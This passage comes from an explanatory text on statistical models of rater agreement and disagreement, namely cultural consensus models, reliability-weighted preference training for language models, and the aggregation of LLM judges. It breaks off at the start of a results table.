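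Anders released these models as free software in *CCTpack* (Anders, 2017), which handles yes-no, ordinal and continuous answers. Few machine learning researchers have used them, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) still describes the use of consensus theory in that field as limited.

### Predicting answers to new questions

One obstacle is that a consensus model can't estimate a group's answer to a question until people in the group have answered it. Its key lists a separate answer for each question, so a group's view of skiing doesn't help predict its view of snowboarding. A developer would have to ask the group again to find out how it would judge a new chatbot reply.

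Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, replace the list with a function. Their infinite deep latent construct model changes the 2014 model in two ways.

The first change uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a word, a text or an image. Similar things get similar embeddings. Each group has a weight for every number in the embedding, and the group's answer for an item is the weighted sum:

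T(v, k) = φₖ · ωᵥ

φₖ is the embedding of item k, and ωᵥ is the group's list of weights. Suppose an embedding of a food had only two numbers, one for how processed the food is and one for how much animal fat it contains, and sausages scored 1 and 2. A group with weights of −1 and −1 would give sausages a T of −3, which is 0.05 on a healthiness scale from 0 to 1. A group with weights of −1 and +1 would give them a T of 1, or 0.73. The model can calculate these values even if neither group has rated sausages, as long as each has rated enough other foods for the model to estimate its weights. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, often more than there are rated items, so the model uses a prior that pulls the weights towards zero.

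The second change removes the need to set the number of groups. The model uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. One can picture it as breaking a stick of length 1 into pieces, where each piece's length is the share of people in one group. The first break takes a random part of the stick for group 1, the second takes a random part of what remains for group 2, and so on. A parameter, α, controls the size of the breaks. If α is 1, each break takes half of the remaining stick on average, so the expected shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In practice, the researcher caps the number of groups to save computing time, and many of the possible groups end up with no members.

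The program then estimates everything together: each person's group, competence and biases, and each group's weights and difficulty values.

Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 datasets. In 33 of them, people judged computer-generated faces for traits such as trustworthiness, happiness or age. The other seven covered jokes, leaders, the healthiness of foods and the riskiness of technologies and activities. For each dataset, they fitted the model to about 80% of the items and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating.

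The model's average R² was 0.41 with many keys and 0.33 when it kept the embeddings but had only one key. The traditional consensus model scored almost zero because it cannot predict new items. When Gürkan and Suchow shuffled the embeddings between items in the leadership data, their model's R² also fell to zero, so its predictions depend on what the items are.

A question can need several keys because its right answer differs from person to person. In one of the face judgments, people decided whether a face looked like them. A single key would be wrong for this question even if nobody made an error, and R² rose from 0.35 with one key to 0.49 with several.

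The largest improvement, from 0.26 to 0.55, was for whether a face had long hair. The model estimated that the raters belonged to seven cultures, but it's hard to believe that these cultures had different views of hair length. Some raters may have misread the scale. Because the model requires every scale bias to be positive, it can't treat using the scale backwards as a bias. It can only put raters who do this in a separate group with its own answer key.

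### How many groups are there?

Gürkan and Suchow found more than one culture in all 40 datasets, and 4.8 on average. They counted every group with at least one member, so these numbers are weaker evidence of cultural diversity than they seem. For judgments of age, they found two cultures, but the entropy they report, which measures how evenly people are spread over the groups, is low enough to imply that fewer than one rater in 100 belonged to the second. The model sorted the 5,000 people who rated jokes into 12 cultures, but using 12 answer keys predicted their ratings of new jokes no better than using one.

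The number of groups expected under the prior, before anyone has answered a question, also grows with the sample size. With an α of 1, it is about six for 210 people and about nine for 5,000. The model fitted to 210 people's ratings of leaders had seven groups.

The number also depends on which other differences between people the model allows. Gürkan and Suchow refitted the leadership ratings several times, each time holding one parameter constant:

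| Held constant | Groups found | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.35 |
| Scale bias | 1 | 0.31 |
| Shift bias | 2 | 0.25 |
| Competence | 10 | 0.23 |
| Item difficulty | 8 | 0.24 |

Gürkan and Suchow report seven groups for the full model elsewhere in the paper. If everyone must be equally competent, the model can no longer describe some people as noisy members of a group, which may be why it creates more groups. The groups disappeared when the model couldn't represent scale bias, which is harder to explain because differences in scale use might be expected to show up as extra groups. Gürkan and Suchow suggest that the model needs to account for scale use before it can detect group differences. The ratings were the same every time, so a finding of "six cultures of leadership" depends partly on the choice of model.

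An earlier paper gives another reason for caution about the number of cultures. In *Cultural alignment of machine-vision representations* (2022), Gürkan and Suchow applied a similar model to the same collection of face judgments. Several keys again predicted better than one for every trait, but the model found between 4 and 29 cultures per trait, compared with between 2 and 8 in the 2023 version. The 2022 fit used different priors and a much shorter computer run.

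### Four views of responsible AI

Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, used a many-key model without embeddings to study what Americans think of AI. In September 2021, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,105 adults 62 questions about the harms, benefits, uses and regulation of AI. Each question had four answers, from most negative (1) to most positive (4).

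The model found four groups. These are their answers to five of the questions, with 0 as the most negative and 1 as the most positive:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,217 | 504 | 218 | 166 |
| Concern about less personal interaction | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Likelihood of smarter technology | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Responsibility of automating factory jobs | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
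| Trust in universities to set standards | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| AI's role in threats to democracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Gürkan and Suchow conclude that the American public holds four consensus beliefs about responsible AI. The groups holding these beliefs did not correspond clearly to age, gender or location. Gürkan and Suchow attribute this to people encountering many different views online and in their social networks.

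Groups 3 and 4, which together make up 18% of the sample, may not be cultures. On every question in the table, group 3 is close to 0 and group 4 is close to 1, which is also what we would see if people chose the same end of the scale throughout to finish the survey quickly. The table overstates how extreme these groups are, because Gürkan and Suchow picked the question in each section on which the groups differed most. But Gürkan and Suchow also describe group 3 as consistently more negative than the others across the survey, and group 4 as consistently more positive. Some people do distrust everything about AI, and they would give the same answers as careless respondents. The weak link with demographics fits either explanation.

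Groups 1 and 2 are more informative because their answers vary with the question. Group 2 is moderately positive about smarter technology and much more positive about universities. People clicking through the survey would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

### Telling dissent from error

A many-key model can treat dissenters as competent, but it can do the same for careless raters. This problem is easiest to see in a faster procedure for large datasets that Gürkan and Suchow propose in the 2023 paper. The procedure starts with everyone in one group, estimates a single key, and finds the person who fits it worst. If that person's fit is below a threshold chosen by the researcher, their answers become the key of a new group, and everyone moves to the group whose key fits them best. The procedure then re-estimates the keys and repeats these steps until everyone fits well enough.

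In the 8–2 example, one of the two dissenters would start a new group and the other would join it. Someone who guessed at every question would also start a new group, but probably nobody would join it. The only evidence that the dissenters have a standard is that two of them agree, so a lone expert who is right when everyone else is wrong looks the same as a lone guesser.

When raters share only a few items, guessers can also agree with each other by chance. Suppose 100 raters all guess at yes-no questions. They form 4,950 pairs, and if each pair has five questions in common, about 155 pairs will agree on all five. With 20 questions in common, we should expect no pair to agree on all of them. Most annotation projects collect so few ratings per item that many pairs of raters share few items or none.

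If raters give the same label every time, more data won't show whether they are guessing or share an answer key. Suppose several people mark every chatbot reply "safe". Under the 2012 model, they could have a competence of 0 and always guess "safe", or they could be perfectly competent members of a group whose key is "safe" for every reply. Both descriptions give their labels a probability of 1, however many replies they rate, so only the prior can favour one over the other. Psychiatrist C's boundaries scores present nearly the same problem, and only an interview settled it.

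Researchers can plan for this when they design the task. Asking some questions twice helps identify people who guess at random, since they will often contradict themselves. Asking some questions in reverse identifies those who always choose the same end of the scale, which is one benefit of the paired opposites in Gatewood and Cameron's survey. Researchers can also use prediction from embeddings as a test, without adding questions. If a group's weights predict its ratings of new items, and those ratings differ from one item to another, its members are responding to the content.

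People who share an answer key may still be wrong. Those who assume that a state's largest city is its capital, for example, would make predictable mistakes about many states. A many-key model could put them in one group and better-informed people in another, and it would treat both keys as equally valid. McCoy and Prelec designed their model for this situation, but it assumes a single correct answer, so a researcher has to decide whether there is one before choosing between the two kinds of model. That decision is easy for state capitals, but people disagree about whether there is a single correct answer for the flat-earth conversation in DICES.

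Agreement within a group can also come from coordination. Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that people who know how the model combines answers could coordinate their own to steer the result, and they leave open how robust the model is to this. A model with several answer keys seems especially vulnerable, because people who copy one another look like a culture with unusually competent members.

### Which key to use

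Even when the groups are real, a person may belong to more than one. Gürkan and Suchow point out that people follow different norms in different settings and that their loyalties change. A rater might share the majority's view of medical advice and a minority's view of jokes, and a model that assigns this rater to a single group will treat the answers that fit the other group as errors. Mixed-membership models let a person belong to several groups to different degrees. Gross and Manrique-Vallier (2012) used one in *A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses* to study political beliefs, which often combine positions from different camps.

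A developer with several answer keys still has to decide what the system should do. It could follow the largest group, adapt to each user's group, or give only answers that every group accepts. The developer can use a consensus model to see what each choice would mean for a particular reply, but not to determine which choice is best. Developers face the same decision when they train a model on the preferences of different groups.

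The size of a group is a poor guide unless the sample represents the people whom the system will affect. The 39 people in the largest group of the health survey were a majority of those who happened to follow an online link. Morning Consult recruited and weighted its respondents to resemble the adult population, so group 1's 58% share means more. Even so, being the largest group doesn't make group 1 right about automating factory jobs. And if groups 3 and 4 contain many careless respondents, we don't know how large the sincere groups are.

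Gürkan and Suchow suggest a more modest use, in which developers and policymakers look for the questions on which the groups differ most and those on which they agree. In their survey, the groups differed most about automating factory jobs, while all but group 4 were strongly concerned about AI systems making decisions that nobody can explain. A company could act on that concern without first deciding which group's answer key to follow, although it would be overruling the 166 people in group 4, if their answers reflect their views.

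## Training language models on preferences from people who disagree

When five people compare two chatbot answers and split 3–2, most training methods treat the result like a 5–0 vote. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by fitting Dawid and Skene's model to the comparisons before training on them. Whether this is an improvement depends on why the two dissenters chose differently. The language model should learn little from their votes if they overlooked a mistake, but if they wanted something else from a chatbot, discounting their votes teaches it to ignore people like them.

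### What a reward model assumes about raters

A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a score, r. Developers fit the scores to raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

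−log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer).

Later training on these scores penalizes the language model for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model. It uses the same formula but scores an answer by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began.

The formula has no term for who made each choice. If 60% of raters prefer answer a, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whether every rater wavers between two similar answers or 60% firmly prefer a and 40% firmly prefer b. Pooling everyone's choices therefore treats the raters as if they shared the same preferences and differed only by random error.

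In 2013, Xi Chen and colleagues added a reliability parameter, η, for each rater. In their model, Crowd-BT,

P(rater j prefers a to b) = ηⱼ × P(a beats b) + (1 − ηⱼ) × P(b beats a).

A rater with an η of 1 follows the shared scores, one with an η of 0.5 guesses, and one with an η of 0 reverses their order. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) instead simulates raters by multiplying the difference in scores by a number β for each rater. This resembles GLAD, with the difference in scores in place of an item's easiness.

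η and β describe different kinds of unreliability. If the scores differ by 2, a rater with an η of 0.8 and a rater with a β of 0.5 both pick the better answer 73% of the time. If the scores differ by 6, the rater with a β of 0.5 is right 95% of the time, but the rater with an η of 0.8 is still wrong on one pair in five, as a careless person might be. Both versions use a single set of scores for everyone.

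### Dawid and Skene's model in preference training

Huang and colleagues used 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters from a dataset called MultiPref and 11,824 comparisons from another called HelpSteer2. They reduced each judgment of helpfulness to one of three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. They then ran the EM algorithm with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater, and used the results as follows:

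1. Give each pair its most probable label, and drop the pairs labelled as ties.
2. Score each rater's reliability as the average of the diagonal of their confusion matrix.
3. For each pair, ignore votes for a tie and let P be the share of reliability on one side. Compute a consistency score, s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
4. Multiply the pair's term in the training loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant.

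If the raters are equally reliable and λ is 1, the weight is 0.88 for a 5–0 vote, 0.64 for 4–1 and 0.51 for 3–2. The adjustment is mild, since an evenly split pair would still keep a weight of 0.5.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how often their answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Qwen's win rate on Arena-Hard fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The gains were larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO. Qwen's length-adjusted win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

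Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels. Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard was 45.4% with the new labels alone and 42.5% with the weights alone. The second figure is lower than with ordinary DPO. The new labels also remove many more pairs from training, because the fitted model classified 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally. Dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about brought the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, although it helped less on AlpacaEval 2.

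HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as a rater, even though "Rater 1" may be a different person from one pair to the next. They argue that scores still differ systematically between positions, both in how high they are and in how widely they separate two answers. But the method improved most of the HelpSteer2 results too, so an improvement isn't good evidence that the method has identified which people are reliable.

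These are also the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues traced more of the sampled disagreements to length than to errors in the answers. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and doesn't imply one objectively correct answer. That interpretation doesn't change the calculation, so a rater who likes short answers when most people like long ones will still get a lower reliability score. The benchmarks can't show whether this matters, because they use a language model as the judge and don't include the dissenting raters' opinions of the result.

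### Reliability weights and minority raters

Chhan and colleagues use a simpler estimate of reliability. Every rater labels every pair +1 or −1, and they compute the covariance between any two raters' labels. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each rater a weight, much as the first factor does in the consensus model. They then relabel each pair with the sign of the weighted sum of its votes and train the reward model on the new labels.

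They tested this on simulated robots learning to walk or run, with simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters who mostly had error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. The advantage grew when the raters differed more in accuracy. In a crowd where the weighted labels were about four points more accurate, the robots trained on them performed better on all three tasks.

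In another of their experiments, eleven raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, when the two goals conflicted, a weight of roughly zero divided the groups, with the minority below it. A developer can therefore find the minority by looking at the weights, but using only the weighted labels gives the minority's votes almost no influence or counts them in reverse.

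Chhan and colleagues sorted 150 simulated raters, 40 of them in the minority, by weight and then combined the labels within each group. About 1% of the minority's labels were wrong, and none of the majority's were. Later in training, the groups could no longer be told apart because the robot had learned movements that satisfied both goals and the raters had stopped disagreeing. Detecting a minority therefore depends on which pairs the raters see.

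### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

Training without the weights still favors a particular way of combining raters' preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers.

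Suppose there are three possible replies to the flat-earther in DICES. Reply A changes the subject, B politely corrects the user, and C is a long lecture. If 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the results are:

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

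The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. That may be a good compromise, but the result depends on C being among the options. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won. The 60% could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's count to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

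Borda counts also ignore how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. High-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If the information is worth −1 to the 80% of students who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do, its average value is +1.2, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons.

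No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone feels. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average value if people differ only by random variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since it would favour the people with the most extreme preferences.

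Their own method can detect disagreement without information about who the raters are. It gives each answer a range of scores, described for instance by a mean and a spread, instead of a single score. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they mixed the two. A developer can use the spread to find contested answers, but not to identify who disagrees about them.

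### A separate reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first measured how a single reward model treats a minority. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, varied the sizes of the groups, and checked how often the reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
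|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2:1, the reward model already predicted the minority's preferences no better than chance. With larger majorities it did worse than chance, so training on its scores would tend to push the language model away from what the minority wanted.

Their alternative fits a mixture of groups, like the consensus models with several answer keys, but with a reward model in place of each key. They choose the number of groups and then alternate two steps:

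- Assign each user to the reward model that makes that user's choices most probable.
- Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own users.

This is a version of EM that puts each person wholly in one group. The algorithm then trains the language model using all the groups' reward models. At each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that average. Chakraborty and colleagues take this aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. *MPO* (2025) describes the same aim as maximizing a weighted average of the groups' rewards under whichever weights make that average lowest. An ordinary reward model instead weights each group by its share of the data.

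In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model led to positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, the algorithm correctly sorted 60 simulated users into two groups after four rounds. On one pair of groups, the resulting model's answers beat the original Tulu2-7B's 57.5% of the time by one group's standard and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on data with a 10:1 majority, the win rates were 55% and 45%.

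That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting users only when the two groups were the same size. A single reward model trained on equal groups reached 56% and 52%, so the improvement was at most eight points, on a test of 50 prompts. It is also unclear whether the algorithm would find a group that made up a tenth of the users, since consensus models often miss groups that small.

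Deciding which group is worst off is also a problem, because comparisons only determine differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave all its predictions unchanged but make that group look better off. Developers would first have to put the groups' scores on a common scale, which the comparisons don't provide. Even with a common scale, the method can give a tiny group as much influence as a large one, which is a risk if the small group consists of careless raters or people trying to manipulate the model.

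### Finding groups from ratings

A developer could avoid this sorting by grouping raters by age, country or politics. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared such groups with groups found from the ratings. They used one language model to write a description of the values behind some of a person's ratings, such as "High tolerance for offensive language", and trained another to predict ratings from these descriptions.

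From 100 randomly chosen descriptions, an algorithm picked the two, four or eight that predicted everyone's ratings best when each person was matched with one of them. To test the groups, the researchers took people who had played no part in the training, matched each to a description using some of their ratings, and predicted the rest. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Dataset | No information about the rater | Best single demographic question | Groups found from ratings |
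|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of chatbot replies) | 71.8% | 71.6% (country) | 75.6% (2 groups) |
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 52.0% | 59.2% (political ideology) | 60.1% (4 groups) |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 71.4% (importance of religion) | 72.6% (4 groups) |

The groups found from ratings did better in every row, even though there were no more of them than there were demographic groups. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the algorithm saw some of each test rater's own ratings, while the demographic groups used only one answer about the person's background. Using all the demographic questions together gave 61.0% on OpinionQA, slightly better than the four groups.

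Demographics were useful in the opinion survey, where the groups found from ratings largely separated liberals from conservatives. In DICES, demographics added nothing, and the groups in the four-group version did not correspond to age, gender, race, education or country. The demographic differences that Oesterling and colleagues found in DICES may be real on average but do little to predict how a particular person will rate a reply.

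The two DICES groups differ mainly in how readily they call something toxic, which could reflect either their values or their cutoffs. Predicting their ratings of new replies more accurately doesn't show which, because a rater's cutoff would also affect those ratings.

### Predicting each rater separately

Before these grouping methods, *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) proposed predicting each rater's label and then combining the predictions. The network has a shared part, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater. Training uses only the labels that raters gave. For a new text, the network predicts each rater's label, and the developer can take the majority or apply another rule.

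In their hate-speech dataset, 18 raters labelled 27,665 posts, but only about three saw each post. Two posts containing the same slur can therefore get opposite majority labels because different people rated them. The network reduces this problem by learning each rater's pattern from all the posts that rater labelled, about 4,800 on average. Across seven tasks on hate speech and emotions, it predicted the majority label as well as or better than a network trained on majority labels. The disagreement among its predicted labels also matched the raters' actual disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did.

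It is hard to train a separate output layer for a rater who has labelled only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters raters who agree with one another and predicts one label per cluster. This gave better results than either majority labels or a model of each rater, and it took fewer resources to train than the latter.

Both methods let developers postpone deciding whose view should count. A developer who takes the majority of the 18 predicted labels still overrides the minority, but can later combine the labels differently without collecting new ratings or retraining the network.

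### When to discount a dissenting rater

Weighting raters by reliability makes sense when an answer contains something they can get wrong. If two of five raters notice that a chatbot has invented a court case and three don't, majority vote rewards the invention. If the two raters' judgments on other pairs of answers show that they are careful, a model can give their judgments enough weight to override the majority. Weighting all raters equally here would make the language model less truthful without protecting anyone's values.

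In the Pell Grant example, by contrast, low-income students who keep choosing answers about financial aid disagree with the majority, so Dawid and Skene's model would lower their estimated accuracy. They would then also lose influence over pairs unrelated to money, including those where they had spotted a factual error. In ordinary pooling, their votes at least reduce the difference between the two answers' scores.

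Developers disagree about what raters are for, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) shows by comparing influential papers. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers filtered their raters partly by agreement, while Anthropic's banned only a few people whose work was very poor. Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. The 2026 paper distinguishes three roles that a rater's judgment might have: an extension of the developer's own judgment, evidence about something, or an exercise of authority. Filtering by agreement makes sense for the first role if it measures agreement with the developer, and for the second if it measures agreement among independent observers of the same fact. If raters have a right to a say, filtering by agreement takes votes away from people because they disagree.

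Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat disagreement as noise when a task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, but as information worth keeping when the task draws on people's experience and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Even in subjective tasks, they don't consider every label equally valid, because people also get tired and misread instructions.

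They also warn against writing stricter rules just to make raters agree. In one study of television violence, detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would accept that result, but a model fitted to those ratings would have estimated that the raters were highly reliable.

Preference data mix both types of task, often within one pair of answers, where one may be more accurate and the other kinder. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes judging raters by how consistent their choices are. A developer would ask the same question again later, reword it, or swap the order of the answers, and give less weight to people whose choices change. Disagreement between consistent raters would count as a difference in preference, so a low-income student who always prefers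 answers that mention grants wouldn't lose weight for disagreeing with other raters. But consistent raters can still be wrong, so a developer needs to check facts separately.

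## Estimating the reliability of language model judges without human labels

Developers who first used language models to grade outputs usually relied on one strong judge. Such a judge may favour its own answers or longer ones, and its verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, as Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues note in *SkillAggregation* (2024). In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues found that a varied panel of smaller judges, each with an equal vote, could do better than a single large one.

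Giving every judge an equal vote can produce worse results than using the best judge alone. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the majority vote of eight to ten small judges was slightly less accurate than the best of them on all three tasks. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, pooled six small judges with equal weights and got an average correlation of 0.304 with human ratings, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge in each setting. But without human ratings, nobody would know which judge was best. The paper's own weighting method, which was trained on human ratings, reached 0.383, although its improvement over the best judge was not statistically significant.

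Dawid and Skene addressed the same problem of estimating raters' reliability without known correct answers, but data from language model judges differ somewhat from crowdsourced data. A crowd worker may label 20 items out of thousands, while a language model can rate every item, leaving no gaps in the table of ratings. However, a panel has perhaps five or ten judges, compared with hundreds of workers in a crowdsourcing project. Test sets with human ratings are also small. Topical-Chat has 360 chatbot replies, and SummEval has 1,600 summaries of news articles.

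Ahn treats these small sets as a main obstacle to estimating reliability, which is right when the developer has only a few outputs of the relevant kind. A developer with more outputs could have the judges rate thousands of extra replies and keep the 360 labelled ones for checking the result, because a method that needs no human labels can also learn from unlabelled outputs.

### Correcting a win rate

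An early application of Dawid and Skene's model to judges concerned win rates, meaning how often one model's output beats another's. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, start from the way a judge's errors distort this figure. Suppose people prefer model A's output on a share p of the prompts. The judge agrees with them with probability q₀ when they prefer A and q₁ when they prefer B. The judge then reports a win rate for A of

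k = p × q₀ + (1 − p)(1 − q₁).

If p is 0.8 and the judge is right 70% of the time in both cases, k is 0.62, so the two models look more alike than they are. If we know the judge's accuracy, we can undo the distortion:

p = (k + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is the judge's competence in the 1988 consensus model. When competence is low, a small error in the judge's assumed accuracy can change the corrected win rate a lot. For example, when k is 0.62, the corrected win rate is 0.90 if we assume an accuracy of 65%, and 0.74 if we assume 75%.

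Gao and colleagues estimated the win rate and the judges' accuracies together, using a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's model with a prior mean accuracy of about two thirds. Without human labels, this correction reduced the error in the win rate on three datasets, left it unchanged on one and increased it on two. The average error rose from 0.132 to 0.134. The method was generally more accurate than the raw win rate once people had labelled about 30% of the outputs.

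The panel may be part of the difficulty. On three of the datasets, it consisted of GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each with three prompts, and a model probably repeats many of its errors when the prompt changes. The judges' accuracy also depended on which models they were comparing. With one prompt, Gemini agreed with people 80% of the time when they preferred the first model's output and 43% when they preferred the second's. Gao and colleagues explain that a judge more easily recognizes a win by the generally better model. A confusion matrix estimated on one pair of models may therefore be wrong for another pair.

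### A model for ordered scores

Dawid and Skene's model treats the scores 1 to 5 as five unrelated categories. AGORA, Ahn's method, uses their order. It gives each output a quality, θ, which can be any number, and assumes that a judge becomes more likely to reach each score as quality rises:

P(judge i gives at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αᵢθ − βᵢₖ)))

This is the graded-response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for tests with ordered answers. The discrimination, α, measures how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality. The thresholds, β, describe how the judge uses the scale, with one threshold each for reaching 2, 3, 4 and 5. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the probability of each score. For a judge with an α of 2 and thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the probabilities are:

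| Output | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (θ = 0) | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| Better (θ = 1) | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |

A more lenient judge, whose thresholds are all lower by 2, would give the average output the scores in the second row. In the model, a 4 from the lenient judge can therefore count the same as a 3 from the stricter one. If a judge's α is close to zero, both rows are nearly the same and the scores carry almost no information.

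On a five-point scale, the graded-response model has 5 numbers to estimate for each judge (one discrimination and four thresholds), while a confusion matrix has 20. If five judges rate 50 outputs, there are only 250 ratings from which to estimate 25 numbers with the graded-response model or 100 with confusion matrices. However, the graded-response model can't describe a judge whose errors don't follow the order of the scale, such as one that confuses 1s with 5s. It can still describe a judge that always scores one point too high. On a yes-or-no scale, both models have two numbers per judge and are equivalent for judges that do better than chance.

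Benchmarks often include scores for each output on several dimensions. An incoherent summary is often less relevant too, so its coherence scores are evidence about its relevance. AGORA assumes that an output's qualities on different dimensions come from a joint normal distribution with a correlation matrix, R. If coherence and relevance have a correlation of 0.6, a summary whose coherence is one standard deviation above average has an expected relevance 0.6 standard deviations above average, before anyone rates its relevance. But AGORA also assumes that, given the output's qualities, a judge's scores on different dimensions are independent. If a judge likes a fluent summary and therefore gives it higher scores on every dimension, AGORA will attribute some of that increase to the summary's quality.

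The EM algorithm fits the model by alternating between the outputs and the judges, much as in Dawid and Skene's version:

1. Start with a discrimination of 1 for every judge and no correlation between dimensions.
2. For each output and dimension, compute the posterior probability of 150 possible values of θ from −4.5 to 4.5, given the judges' scores. Then draw 300 combinations of values across the dimensions and weight them by how well they fit the current R.
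3. Re-estimate each judge's discrimination and thresholds to make the judge's scores as probable as possible, averaging over the uncertainty about θ. A penalty keeps the discrimination of an almost perfectly predictable judge from growing without limit.
4. Re-estimate R from how the qualities vary together, pulling the correlations slightly towards zero.

After twelve rounds of steps 2 to 4, AGORA estimates each output's quality as the average of its posterior distribution and converts it back to the original scale. If the resulting order runs against the order given by the judges' plain average, the program reverses it. The reversal again relies on the assumption that the raters are right more often than wrong.

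An output's estimated quality is approximately a weighted average of the quality that each judge's score implies. A judge's weight is the square of its discrimination, α², multiplied by a factor that depends on the output. This factor is large when the output's quality is near one of the judge's thresholds, where a small change in quality would change the score, and small where the judge gives nearly every output the same score. All else equal, a judge with half the discrimination of another gets a quarter of the weight.

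### Fifty outputs or thousands

Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The panels rated the outputs in SummEval, Topical-Chat and WMT22, a set of 19,725 passages translated from English into German. Ahn then measured how well each method's scores ranked the outputs by comparison with human ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical. Each benchmark appears twice below, first with random sets of 50 outputs and then with all of them:

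| Method | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
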